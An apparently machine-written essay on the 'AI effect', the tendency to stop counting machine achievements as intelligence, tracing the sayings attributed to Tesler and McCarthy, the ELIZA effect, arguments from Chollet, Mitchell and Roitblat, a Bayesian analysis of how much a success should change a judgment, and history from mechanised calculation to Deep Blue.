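# The AI effect: how machine achievements stop counting as intelligence

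## What the AI effect is and the terms needed to discuss it

The AI effect is people's tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence, or a system as artificial intelligence (AI), once machines have mastered the task. For example, AI researchers once worked on optical character recognition, the conversion of images of printed or handwritten letters into text. In the early 2000s, the British magazine Prospect listed computer-vision systems that read handwritten postcodes among the routinely used technologies that had once been part of AI research. Phones and office scanners now recognize text too, but few people who copy text from a photograph would say they had used AI. Wikipedia's *AI effect* lists character recognition among AI-derived software that isn't called AI, though it cites a law firm's article on explainable AI, which is weak evidence of how people in general talk.

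### The sayings and their sources

Most discussions of the AI effect start from "Tesler's Theorem". In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter worded it as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and credited it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. Tesler rejected that wording in the CV on his website, where he dated the remark to about 1970 and gave his actual words as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He explained that many people define humanity partly by an intelligence that only humans supposedly have, so they think whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something else.

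The correction rests on Tesler's own memory. Garson O'Toole's *Quote* (2024), a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, gives a dated chronology of sayings of this kind. Its earliest example of the "intelligence" wording is from 2017, when the chess champion Garry Kasparov attributed it to Tesler. Hofstadter's wording is documented almost forty years earlier, even if Tesler is the better authority on what he meant.

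The two wordings differ in meaning. Tesler's own version is about intelligence, a property that people ascribe to minds, and what counts as intelligence shrinks as machines advance. Someone who reasons this way and learns that software reads handwriting concludes either that reading handwriting never took intelligence or that the software does it without any. This reasoning can fairly be called "denying intelligence." Hofstadter's version is about AI, the name of a research field and its products. It describes people dropping the AI label from a system once it works, whether or not they consider the system intelligent.

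Either can happen without the other. Video game players call a computer-controlled opponent "the AI", mostly without thinking it is intelligent. A postal engineer may never call a sorting machine AI and still believe that reading a stranger's messy handwriting takes intelligence, whether a person or a machine does it.

Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the history of AI research *Machines Who Think* (1979, second edition 2004), described both the denial that programs are intelligent and the AI field's loss of credit for them, without separating the two. She writes that every time somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics answered "that's not thinking". Her "odd paradox", which Wikipedia quotes from the second edition, is about the loss of credit. Other fields quickly absorbed the AI programs that worked, and the programs turned into "silent partners"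 there, leaving AI researchers with only the problems that nobody had cracked. This can happen without anyone thinking less of the programs. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, gave much the same account. A useful discovery spun off into a specialty with its own name, and outsiders then asked why the central field was making so little progress.

A version older than Tesler's or McCorduck's appeared in print in 1971, when Donald Michie credited the computer scientist Bertram Raphael with the view that AI is a collective name for problems "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer". This is close to a truism as a definition of a research field, since researchers in every field work on unsolved problems. O'Toole finds shorter and sourer variants through the 1980s, such as "If it's useful, it isn't AI" (1982) and "If it works, it isn't AI" (1984).

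The version that now circulates most under a famous name is "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". It is usually attributed to John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". Books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman all repeat that attribution, relying on a single 2012 article by Moshe Vardi. O'Toole could not trace it back further than October 2011, after McCarthy's death. Edward Geist, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2016, also credited McCarthy with the name "AI effect".

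Most of the people in O'Toole's chronology built AI systems or worked alongside people who did. They were complaining, with some wit, about credit they felt the field had lost. Their sayings are good evidence that AI researchers have long believed in the AI effect, but we can't infer much from them about how common it is.

### A claim about judgment, and what would test each claim

A further claim, which goes beyond both of Tesler's wordings, is that people stop seeing a decision as a judgment at all when they hand it to a machine. McCorduck's "silent partners" comes close to this claim, as does one of her answers in a question-and-answer text on the archive page *Literature/1979/McCorduck*. Asked whether so-called smart computers really think, she pointed to programs that make "difficult judgments, the kind usually left to experts", choose among plausible alternatives and act on the choice.

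If programs do that, people who regard them as ordinary software could stop noticing the judgments as well as the intelligence. This inference needs its own evidence, because a shopper can believe that her bank's fraud filter has no intelligence and still be furious that it refused her card.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines the AI effect as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence while machines fail at it, and to reclassify the task once a machine succeeds. To show the effect, a researcher therefore needs opinions from before and after a machine succeeds, preferably from the same people. If one critic said in 1960 that checkers takes thought, and another said in 1980 that a checkers program does not think, this does not show that either changed their mind. An experiment can avoid this problem by telling one group that machines can do a task and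 another that they cannot, then asking both how much intelligence the task takes.

Intelligence tests provide similar written evidence. *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025) discusses psychologist Robert Sternberg's account that the spread of calculating machines led psychologists to give numerical calculation less weight in tests where it had been prominent, such as Louis Thurstone's Primary Mental Abilities tests of 1938. Character recognition is weaker evidence, because the fact that AI researchers worked on it shows that the problem belonged to their field, but not whether anyone thought that telling a 4 from a 9 required intelligence.

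Dropping the label is easier to measure, because a researcher can count how often product descriptions, research papers or laws call a given technique AI each year, but the counts are hard to interpret. The American Scholar says that new software regularly passes for AI when it first appears, particularly if the institution that made it has "AI" in its name, and is later seen as just an application. This is the same pattern as in Hofstadter's wording.

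Use of the word "AI" also rises and falls for other reasons. The linguist Emily Bender (2026) argues that it was a marketing term from the start. In her account, McCarthy and his co-authors wanted a label for a diverse set of problems that would appeal to a funding agency and set their work apart from Norbert Wiener's cybernetics. Researchers who adopt a name to get funding may also drop it for the same reason. Wikipedia reports that many did so in the early 1990s, when funding for AI had collapsed, though its editors have marked the statement as lacking a source. The label can also stay on familiar software. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) describes everyone who works with computers as a regular user of AI systems, if only indirectly through search engines, and so applies the label to software that has been routine for decades. A falling count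 for one technique therefore means little unless the researcher compares it with overall use of the word during the same years.

Testing the judgment claim requires comparing two kinds of record. The first shows who or what settles the outcome in practice, such as how often a clerk departs from the software's proposed result. The second shows how the organisation, the public and the people affected described the decision before and after the software arrived. The claim fails if they still treat the decision as a judgment that someone must answer for, by appealing against it or demanding reasons. It also fails if the task involved little judgment to begin with. For example, a machine that misreads a postcode and sends a letter to the wrong town has made an error, but few people would have called the sorting a judgment when a postal worker did it.

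### Terms for the changes people make

Renormalization is a shift in what people treat as normal, so that a change that once stood out no longer does. Route planning stopped seeming like AI without anyone having to argue for the change or even notice it. The statistician Cosma Shalizi remarks in his notebook entry *Artificial Intelligence* that everyone now has a phone that plans complicated routes so well that we rely on it continually, yet none of us look at it as a mind. He lists planning and scheduling among the topics that once seemed part of AI and became "just part of computing".

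Goalpost-moving is more deliberate. It means changing a criterion after a machine has met it, to avoid the conclusion the criterion was meant to support. For example, a man might say that he will call a machine intelligent when it can read his handwriting, then require that it also understand the letter once a machine has read it. Showing that he moved the goalposts requires his earlier statement, the machine's success, and some reason to think he changed the requirement to escape the conclusion rather than because he learned something about reading. Wikipedia cites McCorduck's paradox as an example of moving the goalposts, but it does not fit very well because her passage mentions no criterion that anyone set or changed. She describes something closer to renormalization.

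A proxy task is one that people use as a sign of a wider ability. Chess is the standard example. Ernest Davis's *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* recalls that Hofstadter speculated in 1979 that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might turn down a game because it was bored and wanted to talk about poetry. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat Kasparov.

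José Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems, gives the means to say exactly what goes wrong with a proxy. He writes the average performance of a system π on a set of tasks M as

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

The sum runs over the tasks μ in M. R(π, μ) is the system's result on one task, E is the expected value of that result, and p(μ) is the probability of drawing that task. The sum measures only performance on M. It supports a conclusion about an ability only if the tasks in M represent everything that the ability covers, and engineers who know M in advance can build a system for M alone. For chess, M contained only one task. This analysis fits Hernández-Orallo's description of the AI effect, in which tasks often cease to be AI problems once machines solve them "without full-fledged intelligence". Unlike the sayings of the 1980s, his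 description allows that people may be right to reclassify a task.

A fixed criterion is a test or definition that someone writes down before the result is known and does not change afterwards. The usual candidate is the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950. It judges a machine by whether an interrogator can tell it from a human in a written conversation. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) argues that the test is valuable because it has long served as a shared definition and goal. Under this definition, each task that AI takes over from people adds to what counts as machine thinking, whereas under the AI effect the same task would stop counting.

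Hernández-Orallo is more sceptical. He holds that Turing offered the imitation game as a philosophical instrument and that later readers mistook it for an actual test, which led competition organisers to run it in several versions. A stricter criterion would be a stated error rate on handwritten postcodes that the developers have never seen. Nobody has such a clear criterion for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a disputed term for a machine with the breadth of human cognitive ability.

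In delegated judgment, a machine in practice sets the outcome of a choice that has consequences for someone. For example, Prospect reported that nine of the ten largest credit-card companies in the United States used neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, to watch for unusual spending that could indicate fraud. If such a program blocks a payment and nobody reviews the case, the program has decided whether the customer can pay. It is then an automated decision system, meaning software that makes or materially shapes a decision about a person or case, whatever the software is called. If a bank employee has to confirm each block and confirms them all unread, the bank's files will show the employee as the decision-maker. That is a nominal human decision, one that is recorded as a person's but follows the machine's output with little or no review.

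### The ELIZA effect

People also make the opposite mistake, called the ELIZA effect, of crediting a program with more understanding than it has. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. When a user said her boyfriend had made her come there, it asked whether her boyfriend had made her come there. Users still began to credit it with understanding, and Weizenbaum later wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". According to *AI Narrative Breakdown*, a system triggers the effect when it mimics human expression, appearance or behaviour just well enough.

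Professionals and the press can also overestimate machines. In 2014 Kevin Warwick of the University of Reading organised a Turing test competition in London that drew wide publicity. Hernández-Orallo calls the reaction "preposterous", because the results hardly differed from those of earlier contests, or even from what ELIZA could do fifty years before. Language models, which are trained to predict text and can then answer questions, write and program, give users far more reason to overestimate them than ELIZA did. It is also harder to tell when a user is overestimating them, because they can in fact do much of what they appear able to do.

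Users of the same program can be credulous or dismissive. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, who popularised the term ELIZA effect, saw some people try hard to expose ELIZA as a "mere machine", while many more avoided questions that would have made it talk nonsense. *In Defense of the Turing Test* calls the AI effect the "conceptual dual" of the ELIZA effect and argues that Turing had anticipated both by 1948. In a report that year, under the heading "Intelligence as an Emotional Concept", he observed that we are little tempted to imagine intelligence in a thing if we can "explain and predict its behaviour". An expert and a novice could therefore disagree about whether the same machine is intelligent. Turing's 1950 forecast about general usage ran against the AI effect, since he expected educated opinion to change so much that one could speak of machines thinking without expecting contradiction.

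A poll in which most respondents call a chatbot intelligent therefore does not refute the AI effect, since the same respondents may have stopped counting route planning and handwriting recognition as intelligence years earlier. A dismissive remark about a chatbot also does not show that the speaker underrates it. To show that, a researcher needs a measure of the machine's abilities that does not depend on anyone's impression of it.

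## Arguments about why achievements are reclassified, and when that is justified

People who complain about the AI effect usually treat it as a bias, in which critics withdraw credit from a machine because they have seen how it works or because they want to keep intelligence for humans. Others reply that the critics are mostly right, since a machine's success at chess or translation often shows that the task needed less intelligence than people had thought. A critic can dismiss a machine out of vanity and still be right, so evidence about why people reclassify an achievement doesn't settle whether the change is justified.

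### What explaining a program does to its audience

Turing remarked in 1948 that we rarely imagine intelligence in a thing whose behaviour we can explain and predict. Weizenbaum made a similar point in *ELIZA* (1966), the paper that described his program, which he opened with the maxim that to explain is to explain away. He pictured an observer who learns how an impressive program works, thinks "I could have written that", and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the shelf for curios. Weizenbaum did not think this unfair. He wrote the paper to bring about the same change of mind about ELIZA, and added that few programs needed it more.

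The way ELIZA works explains why he thought so. The program scans the user's sentence for a keyword. Each keyword has a list of templates that split the sentence into parts, and each template has rules for building a reply from some of those parts. One template fits any sentence with "you" somewhere before "me". Given "It seems that you hate me", the program can drop the opening words, keep "hate", and produce "What makes you think I hate you". Another rule turns "I am" plus any words into "How long have you been" plus the same words, whatever they mean. If the program finds no keyword, it gives a remark without content or reuses an earlier transformation.

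Someone who learns the "I am" rule can predict that, wherever it applies, ELIZA will ask a user who claims to be a bus timetable how long she has been a bus timetable. Her lower opinion of ELIZA rests on a correct prediction about sentences she has never tried. She also learns that the apparent understanding came from the users. Weizenbaum chose the role of a psychotherapist because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has some purpose in asking. ELIZA's users made the same assumption, and so supplied the background knowledge and the reasoning themselves.

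Weizenbaum's observer also has worse reasons for thinking less of the program. "I could have written that" describes the observer's own skill, and a competent programmer can write a program that learns to play a game better than he does. The observer is also disappointed to find only a collection of procedures, each of which he can understand. If that ruled out intelligence, it would also rule out human intelligence once neuroscientists explained the brain in steps simple enough to follow. An explanation justifies a lower opinion of a program when it reveals narrow limits on what the program can do, but not when it only removes the mystery.

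Turing's remark that intelligence is an "emotional concept" may have a more radical consequence. He meant that whether we call something intelligent depends partly on how we respond to it. On one philosophical reading of his test, a machine thinks if we react to it in the game as we would to something that thinks. Under that reading, a person who stops reacting this way after learning the machine's rules has made no error, and neither has a novice who is still impressed. Anyone who calls the AI effect a bias must therefore reject this reading and hold that whether a machine is intelligent doesn't depend on who is observing it.

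Explanation also accounts for only part of how ordinary people judge machines. Few people who dismiss a chess program know how it chooses its moves, though it may be enough for them that somebody does. Neural networks are harder to fit into this account, because even specialists understand them poorly. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) describes their decision-making as often quite opaque. If explanation were the main cause of the AI effect, people should be slower to dismiss neural networks than the rule-based programs of Weizenbaum's time, and experiments can test this.

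### Keeping intelligence for humans

Tesler thought many people reserve intelligence for humans. Such people can deny that a machine is intelligent without knowing how it works or even looking at it. Tesler also included animals, so someone who wants to keep humans unique should be as reluctant to call a clever crow intelligent as to call a computer intelligent.

At least some people don't reserve intelligence for humans. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, mentions that many people say their dog is more intelligent than OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. This is only an anecdote, and these dog owners might still reserve intelligence for living things. They might also have a point, since a dog can do plenty that a chatbot can't.

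Comparisons with animals can support a good argument against the claim that a machine has human-level intelligence. In 2017, some researchers and journalists described neural networks as having reached that level because they could recognize objects and speech. Darwiche (2017), in *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?*, objected that these abilities barely matched those of many animals. Eagles and snakes had better vision than any laboratory system, cats navigated better than self-driving cars, and dogs could recognize and react to human speech, yet nobody credited any of them with human cognition. The objection resembles Tesler's theorem, but it is justified because an ability found in many creatures without human-level intelligence is poor evidence of that intelligence.

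One reader answered that he knew of no animal that can play Go, the board game at which the program AlphaGo had just beaten the world champion. Darwiche agreed, but pointed out that AlphaGo combined neural networks with search and other techniques that AI researchers had been developing for at least fifty years. That is a fair reply about how much neural networks can do, but it leaves open whether playing Go at that level takes intelligence.

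Researchers also have practical reasons, apart from vanity, to drop the AI label when money is short. Mitchell recalls that when she received her doctorate in 1990, during a slump in the field's reputation, she was advised not to use the term "artificial intelligence" on job applications. Over the next two decades, machine-learning researchers were often quick to distinguish their work from AI for similar reasons. The AI researcher Drew McDermott had predicted in 1984 that if funding collapsed, everybody would hurriedly rename their projects.

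### The case that the critics are right

A writer named Reed complained that people would regard him as highly bright if he beat the world chess champion, but that once we know how a machine does something "intelligent", we stop regarding it as intelligent. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes this complaint and defends the double standard. Chollet argues that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have acquired the skill through a general ability to learn, which they could have used to learn many other things. Skill at chess is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a human, but not in a program, because engineers can build the skill in directly or produce it with enormous amounts of training data.

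Chollet argues that people who complain about the AI effect confuse a process with its product. In his view, researchers showed intelligence when they worked out how to make a computer play chess, and the program is the product of that work. Hernández-Orallo makes the same point about Deep Blue, saying that its research team, with the help of a powerful computer, "actually defeated Kasparov".

This way of assigning credit is awkward, since nobody on the team could have beaten Kasparov, and we don't usually say that a champion's trainer won the match. But Chollet's main point doesn't depend on who gets the credit. Deep Blue's moves are almost no evidence of what else it could learn to do.

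Chollet's conclusion also depends on his definition of intelligence, which is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given the knowledge it starts with and the experience it gets. By this definition, skill at a single task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to learn new skills across a broad range, which is roughly what he designed his ARC benchmark to test. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. Someone who accepted both definitions would still count Deep Blue as a success of AI, while holding that it has little or no intelligence.

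Chollet gives critics a good reason to withdraw credit, but that may not have been their reason. The critics McCorduck describes dismissed checkers programs long before Chollet published his definition. Some may have had the programs' narrowness in mind, and others may have disliked the idea of a thinking machine.

Mitchell's argument also supports reclassification, though she was writing about overconfident forecasts rather than the AI effect. She describes what the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called the first-step fallacy, the assumption that every improvement in a program moves the field along a continuous path to general intelligence. Commentators hailed Deep Blue as a first step, and later IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards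 landing on the moon. If no such path exists, people who were thrilled by Deep Blue in 1997 and unimpressed a few years later had corrected their own mistake.

Some narrow work does lead to something broader, though. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, first appeared in 2017 as a method for machine translation, and few people could have known then how broadly useful it would become. Mitchell's argument is a reason not to assume that a narrow success will lead to broader progress, but it doesn't prove that none will.

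She also explains why people choose misleading proxy tasks. We judge how hard a task is by how hard we find it, and we barely notice the work our brains do when we walk down a crowded pavement without bumping into anyone. Chess seems much harder to us, yet it proved far easier for machines. The names of tests can mislead too, because researchers call them "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" after the skill they hope to measure. By 2021 machines had beaten human scores on several of these tests, which led to headlines about computers that read better than people. Mitchell argues that the tests covered only limited versions of the skills, and that many let machines use shortcuts, which are statistical patterns in the questions that reveal the right answer to a machine without the skill. A reader who believed the headlines and later decided that the programs couldn't really read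 did change her mind, but the criterion she gave up, a high test score, was a bad measure of reading.

Darwiche calls moving the goalposts "an enabling and positive development", but he means moving them closer to the machine, not further away. Early researchers in machine translation measured how far a system fell short of perfect accuracy, partly because intelligence agencies wanted to use it and a mistranslation could cause a political crisis. They compared systems with human translators, for example by having a sentence translated from English into Russian and back. By 2017 the main use was reading foreign web pages, where users are happy with any translation that gives them the gist, so developers in effect measured how far a system's accuracy was above zero. Darwiche sees this change as positive because it made imperfect systems useful and showed that programs can imitate some cognitive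 tasks reasonably well without anyone having to understand those tasks.

Darwiche makes it harder to accuse people who withdraw credit after a success, though he isn't defending them. A critic who complained in 2017 that web translation fell short of a human translator was applying the original standard, which the industry had relaxed. Darwiche's low opinion of translation software applies to the systems available when he wrote. If later systems meet the original standard, a critic who relied on it has to accept the result.

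More recently, Roitblat (2025) argues in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* that anyone who infers general intelligence from a good test score commits the fallacy of affirming the consequent. A generally intelligent system would pass the test, but a system that passes may have done so some other way. He gives the example of a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corners removed, and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. They can't, because each domino covers one square of each colour, and the removed corners have the same colour, which leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. A computer could reach the same answer by trying every arrangement, so the answer alone doesn't show which method was used. On a larger board, the computer would have to start again, whereas someone who had thought of the colours would know the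 answer at once.

Roitblat thinks people who seem to move the goalposts have tacitly recognized this. That reading is generous, and he offers no evidence about what they were thinking.

Roitblat also argues that humans do nearly all the intellectual work behind current AI. They choose the problem, the training data, the design of the network and the measure of success, and leave the machine to adjust numbers. He calls this dependence "anthropogenic debt", and compares the machine to a runner who drives most of a marathon and walks the last few feet. But we credit a student who solves the checkerboard puzzle by thinking of the colours, even though she probably learned the trick from a teacher and certainly learned language and counting from other people. Roitblat could answer that the student can also frame new problems for herself. If so, the machine should be judged on whether it can do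 that too, however much its makers contributed.

### How much a success should change a judgment

Affirming the consequent is a fallacy in deductive logic, where a conclusion has to follow with certainty, but most reasoning about causes doesn't require certainty. Roitblat is right that we can't tell who took the cookies just because they are missing from the jar, but if only one child was at home, the missing cookies are strong evidence against her. How strong depends on how likely they were to disappear without her. Likewise, a machine's success is strong evidence of general intelligence only if the machine was unlikely to succeed without it.

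Bayes' theorem makes this exact. Let G be the hypothesis that a machine is generally intelligent, and S its success at some task. Then

P(G | S) = P(S | G) · P(G) / [P(S | G) · P(G) + P(S | not G) · P(not G)]

Suppose, for illustration, that an observer gives a new machine a probability of 0.1 of being generally intelligent. She thinks a generally intelligent machine would beat the world chess champion with probability 0.9, and any other machine would win with probability 0.05. If the machine wins, her probability that it is generally intelligent rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or 0.67. A second observer agrees with her about everything except special-purpose search, in which a program works through a tree of possible moves and replies. He thinks a machine that can do only this would win with probability 0.8, so the same victory raises his probability from 0.1 to only 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.72),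 or 0.11. The table also shows what each of them should think if the machine loses.

| Chance of success without general intelligence | Probability of general intelligence before the match | After a win | After a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.05 |

Much of the disagreement over chess is about this one number. In 1979 Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone would need general intelligence, which implies a very low value. Suppose the first observer studies Deep Blue after the match and changes her 0.05 to 0.8. The change is justified if she has learned how far search can go in chess and would have used 0.8 from the start had she known. But she then has to use 0.8 for the next chess machine too. She also has to admit that chess was a poor test all along, including in the years when machines kept losing and she took this as a sign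 that they were nowhere near general intelligence.

Successes that are each weak evidence can still add up. For the second observer, each success multiplies the odds of general intelligence by 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125. If one machine succeeds at ten tasks with these chances and the results are independent, the odds grow by a factor of about 3.2 and his probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.27. If the chance of success without general intelligence is 0.5 for each task instead of 0.8, ten successes raise his probability to about 0.98.

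This works only if the same machine does all ten. Ten programs that each do one task provide no evidence that any of them can do the other nine. The results also have to be independent, which they often aren't. Roitblat warns that once a test is public, its questions are likely to end up in the training data of later models, and a model that has memorized the answers to ten tests can pass all ten for that reason alone. So Chollet's defence of the critics works very well for Deep Blue, but less well for a machine that succeeds at many unrelated tasks its makers did not prepare it for.

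### A test of bad faith

The same arithmetic provides a test for bad faith. Whoever would have counted a machine's failure against it must count its success in its favour. If F is failure, then

P(G) = P(S) · P(G | S) + P(F) · P(G | F)

An observer's present opinion must equal the average of the opinions he would hold after each possible result, weighted by how likely he thinks each result is. The second observer gives the machine a 0.81 probability of winning, and 0.81 × 0.111 + 0.19 × 0.053 is about 0.1, which matches his present opinion. If failure would lower his opinion, success must raise it, because otherwise the average would be below 0.1.

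The two changes need not be the same size. For the second observer, a loss would cut the probability roughly in half, while a win raises it by only about a ninth. Someone can therefore consistently say that losing at chess would count heavily against a machine and that winning counts for very little, but she can't say that winning counts for nothing.

A critic might collect absurd machine translations as proof that computers don't understand language, then say, once the translations improve, that translation never had anything to do with understanding. If that is so, his collection proved nothing either. He is arguing in bad faith if he keeps both claims, but not if he withdraws the first, as an honest person who had learned something about translation would.

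Enthusiasts can fail the test too. Anyone who hailed Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov as a first step towards general AI should have been willing to treat a defeat as a setback for general AI, rather than as a problem with one chess program. Applying the test to critics or enthusiasts requires earlier and later statements from the same person.

### Where each side is hardest to answer

A critic can pass the test of bad faith and still be impossible to persuade. She only has to decide, after every success, that a machine without general intelligence was almost as likely to succeed. She will always find some support for this, because every working machine has a method that someone can describe. The best objection to the case for fair correction is that it can excuse any reclassification. If critics always revise their estimate of that likelihood after the result, no achievement could ever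 be strong evidence of general intelligence.

When we judge whether a colleague is intelligent, we go by her work and conversation, without first asking how she produces them. Users can "jailbreak" ChatGPT, or trick it into hateful or fantastical statements, and some people take this as proof that it isn't intelligent. *Intelligence is whatever machines cannot (yet) do* replies that some family members can be misled in the same way, and its author would not call them unintelligent.

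Chollet has an answer to this: we know roughly how humans acquire their skills, and we can't assume that machines acquire theirs in the same way. But his answer depends on our not knowing how a machine acquired its skills, so it weakens as we learn more about that machine. If researchers find that a system picks up unfamiliar skills quickly from little experience, he must call it intelligent by his own definition. Critics who want to be taken seriously can say in advance what result would change their minds, and how likely they think a machine without general intelligence would be to achieve it.

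If she has named ten tasks that supposedly require general intelligence, and narrow programs have since done all ten, she has good reason to doubt that the eleventh requires it. This helps the other side less than it might seem to, because it is also a reason to expect that success at the eleventh task will be weak evidence of general intelligence.

Defenders of the critics can argue that the critics were right in the best-known case, because Deep Blue could only play chess. An observer who had accepted Hofstadter's criterion in 1979 and kept to it in 1997 for the sake of consistency would have wrongly concluded that Deep Blue had general intelligence. Vanity might explain why people misjudge a machine, but that explanation isn't needed here because the critics judged Deep Blue correctly.

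But this reply supports only the critics who denied that Deep Blue was generally intelligent. Many people went further and said that it showed no intelligence at all, or that chess had never needed any. Neither claim follows from the fact that Deep Blue could only play chess. Hernández-Orallo agrees that AI systems mostly solve their tasks without intelligence, but thinks it would be unfair to deny that some of them, especially those that can learn, show some intelligent behaviour.

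## The historical record, from calculation to machine translation

After 1997, some people said that chess had never needed intelligence. Earlier generations had said the same about arithmetic, the oldest well-documented case of the pattern. That case is hard to blame on machines, because people had begun to call arithmetic mindless decades before reliable calculating machines came into common use.

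### Arithmetic

In the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, people took a gift for mental arithmetic as an early sign of mathematical genius. In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, the historian Lorraine Daston (2017) mentions anecdotes about the childhood feats of the mathematicians Euler, Gauss and Ampère. In the 1820s Henry Colebrooke presented Charles Babbage with the Astronomical Society's gold medal for his planned calculating machine, the Difference Engine. Colebrooke praised the machine for substituting "mechanical performance for an intellectual process", so he evidently still thought of calculation as intellectual.

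By then the French engineer Gaspard de Prony had organised calculation like a factory. In 1791 he set out to compute some 200,000 logarithms to at least fourteen decimal places. He had read Adam Smith on the division of labour in pin-making, and he divided the work among three groups. A few distinguished mathematicians chose the formulas, seven or eight people trained in analysis turned them into simple steps, and seventy or eighty workers who knew only elementary arithmetic did the additions and subtractions. Prony called their methods "purely mechanical" and claimed that the least intelligent workers made the fewest errors. Babbage often repeated this claim. In 1832 he wrote that the workers' calculations "may almost be termed mechanical", and he had already proposed a machine to replace the workers.

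Prony may not be a reliable witness. Peaucelle (2012) argues that Prony's office employed about a hundred people over eleven years and produced nothing, and that Prony hid the failure with great skill. In Peaucelle's account, Prony left out his own lapses over the quality of the figures and blamed the government for stopping the work. If that is right, we should be wary of anything Prony wrote about who made the fewest errors, though his remark still had an effect because Babbage believed it.

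Thomas de Colmar invented the Arithmometer, the first calculating machine robust enough to sell, in 1820, but he and his successors sold only about 500 between 1821 and 1865. By 1910 about 18,000 were in use. Even in 1933, according to a survey of calculating machines, scientists still mostly calculated in their heads, with the help of pen, paper and printed tables.

By the late nineteenth century, people who could do huge sums in their heads were performing in vaudeville. Psychologists now held that great mathematicians were rarely brilliant calculators, and that it was even rarer for a brilliant calculator to be a great mathematician. In the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet tested two calculating prodigies and had one compete against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store. The best cashier beat the prodigy at multiplying small numbers, but the prodigy beat all four on problems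 with more digits. Binet concluded that the prodigies had exceptional memory and attention. His lowered opinion of them looks more like a correction than a prejudice, since he had first compared them with other people.

Daston dates the whole change to roughly 1800 to 1970. In her account, people who saw machines calculate concluded that at least some calculation was mindless, not that the machines were intelligent, and human calculators came to seem more mechanical. This is what we would expect from Tesler's wording of the AI effect. But Prony and Babbage had drawn the same conclusion from cheap labour, before any machine took part. Later employers introduced machines and cheaper workers together. At Britain's Nautical Almanac Office, which published astronomical tables for navigators, the new machine operators of the 1930s were unmarried women on low pay, and the superintendent had chosen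 the new methods partly to save money. We therefore can't tell from the historical record how much of calculation's loss of prestige came from the machines and how much from the workers' low status.

Operating the machines still took thought. A 1931 study of machine operators on the French railways counted sixteen steps in each calculation and found that nobody could keep up the necessary attention without rest. But much of the thinking had passed from the person doing the sums to the person planning them. At the Nautical Almanac Office, the superintendent Leslie Comrie used to tell one man to "Do the Moon Transit", and received the finished tables four or five months later. With the machines, he had to divide as many as 120 sets of instructions among six or seven people. Preparing and supervising the work took up 20 to 30 per cent of the whole calculation.

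### Automata and the chess-playing Turk

Eighteenth-century audiences also argued about automata, machines that imitated living creatures. In the late 1730s the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson exhibited a mechanical duck in Paris that swallowed grain and then seemed to excrete it. This was a trick, since the droppings were already inside. Riskin (2003), in *The Defecating Duck, Or, The Ambiguous Origins of Artificial Life*, argues that the duck began a dynamic that has marked the history of artificial life ever since. She says it supported two contradictory ideas, that living creatures are machines and that they are the opposite of machines. The duck is only a forerunner of the AI effect, because Vaucanson hadn't mechanised digestion and so nobody had to decide whether digestion was less remarkable than they had thought.

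Wolfgang von Kempelen's Turk, the most famous automaton of the period, was another fraud. First shown in 1770, it appeared to play chess by machinery but had a human player inside. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe published an essay arguing that it must hide a person. He accepted that a machine like Babbage's, which was still unfinished, could do arithmetic, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before. But he thought chess required a mind, because no move follows necessarily from the last.

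### Chess

Early computer scientists agreed with Poe about the importance of chess, but they expected a machine to succeed at it. In 1950 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote that a skilful chess program would force people either to accept mechanised thinking or to restrict their concept of thinking further. He made this unusually clear prediction of the AI effect before anyone had a working chess program. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. The same year Simon and Newell forecast that a computer would be world champion within ten years. In 1979 Hofstadter speculated that an unbeatable program would need general intelligence.

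Simon and Newell's prediction was off by almost three decades. In February 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of a match against Kasparov, but Kasparov won the match 4 to 2. In May 1997 an improved Deep Blue, which examined about 200 million positions a second, won the rematch 3½ to 2½.

Hofstadter changed his mind after the first game in 1996, more than a year before Deep Blue won a match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the *New York Times*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He added that Kasparov could still be a deep thinker, since you can bypass deep thinking in chess just as you can fly without flapping your wings. This is a clear case of denying intelligence, but Hofstadter was open about what he used to believe and what had changed his mind.

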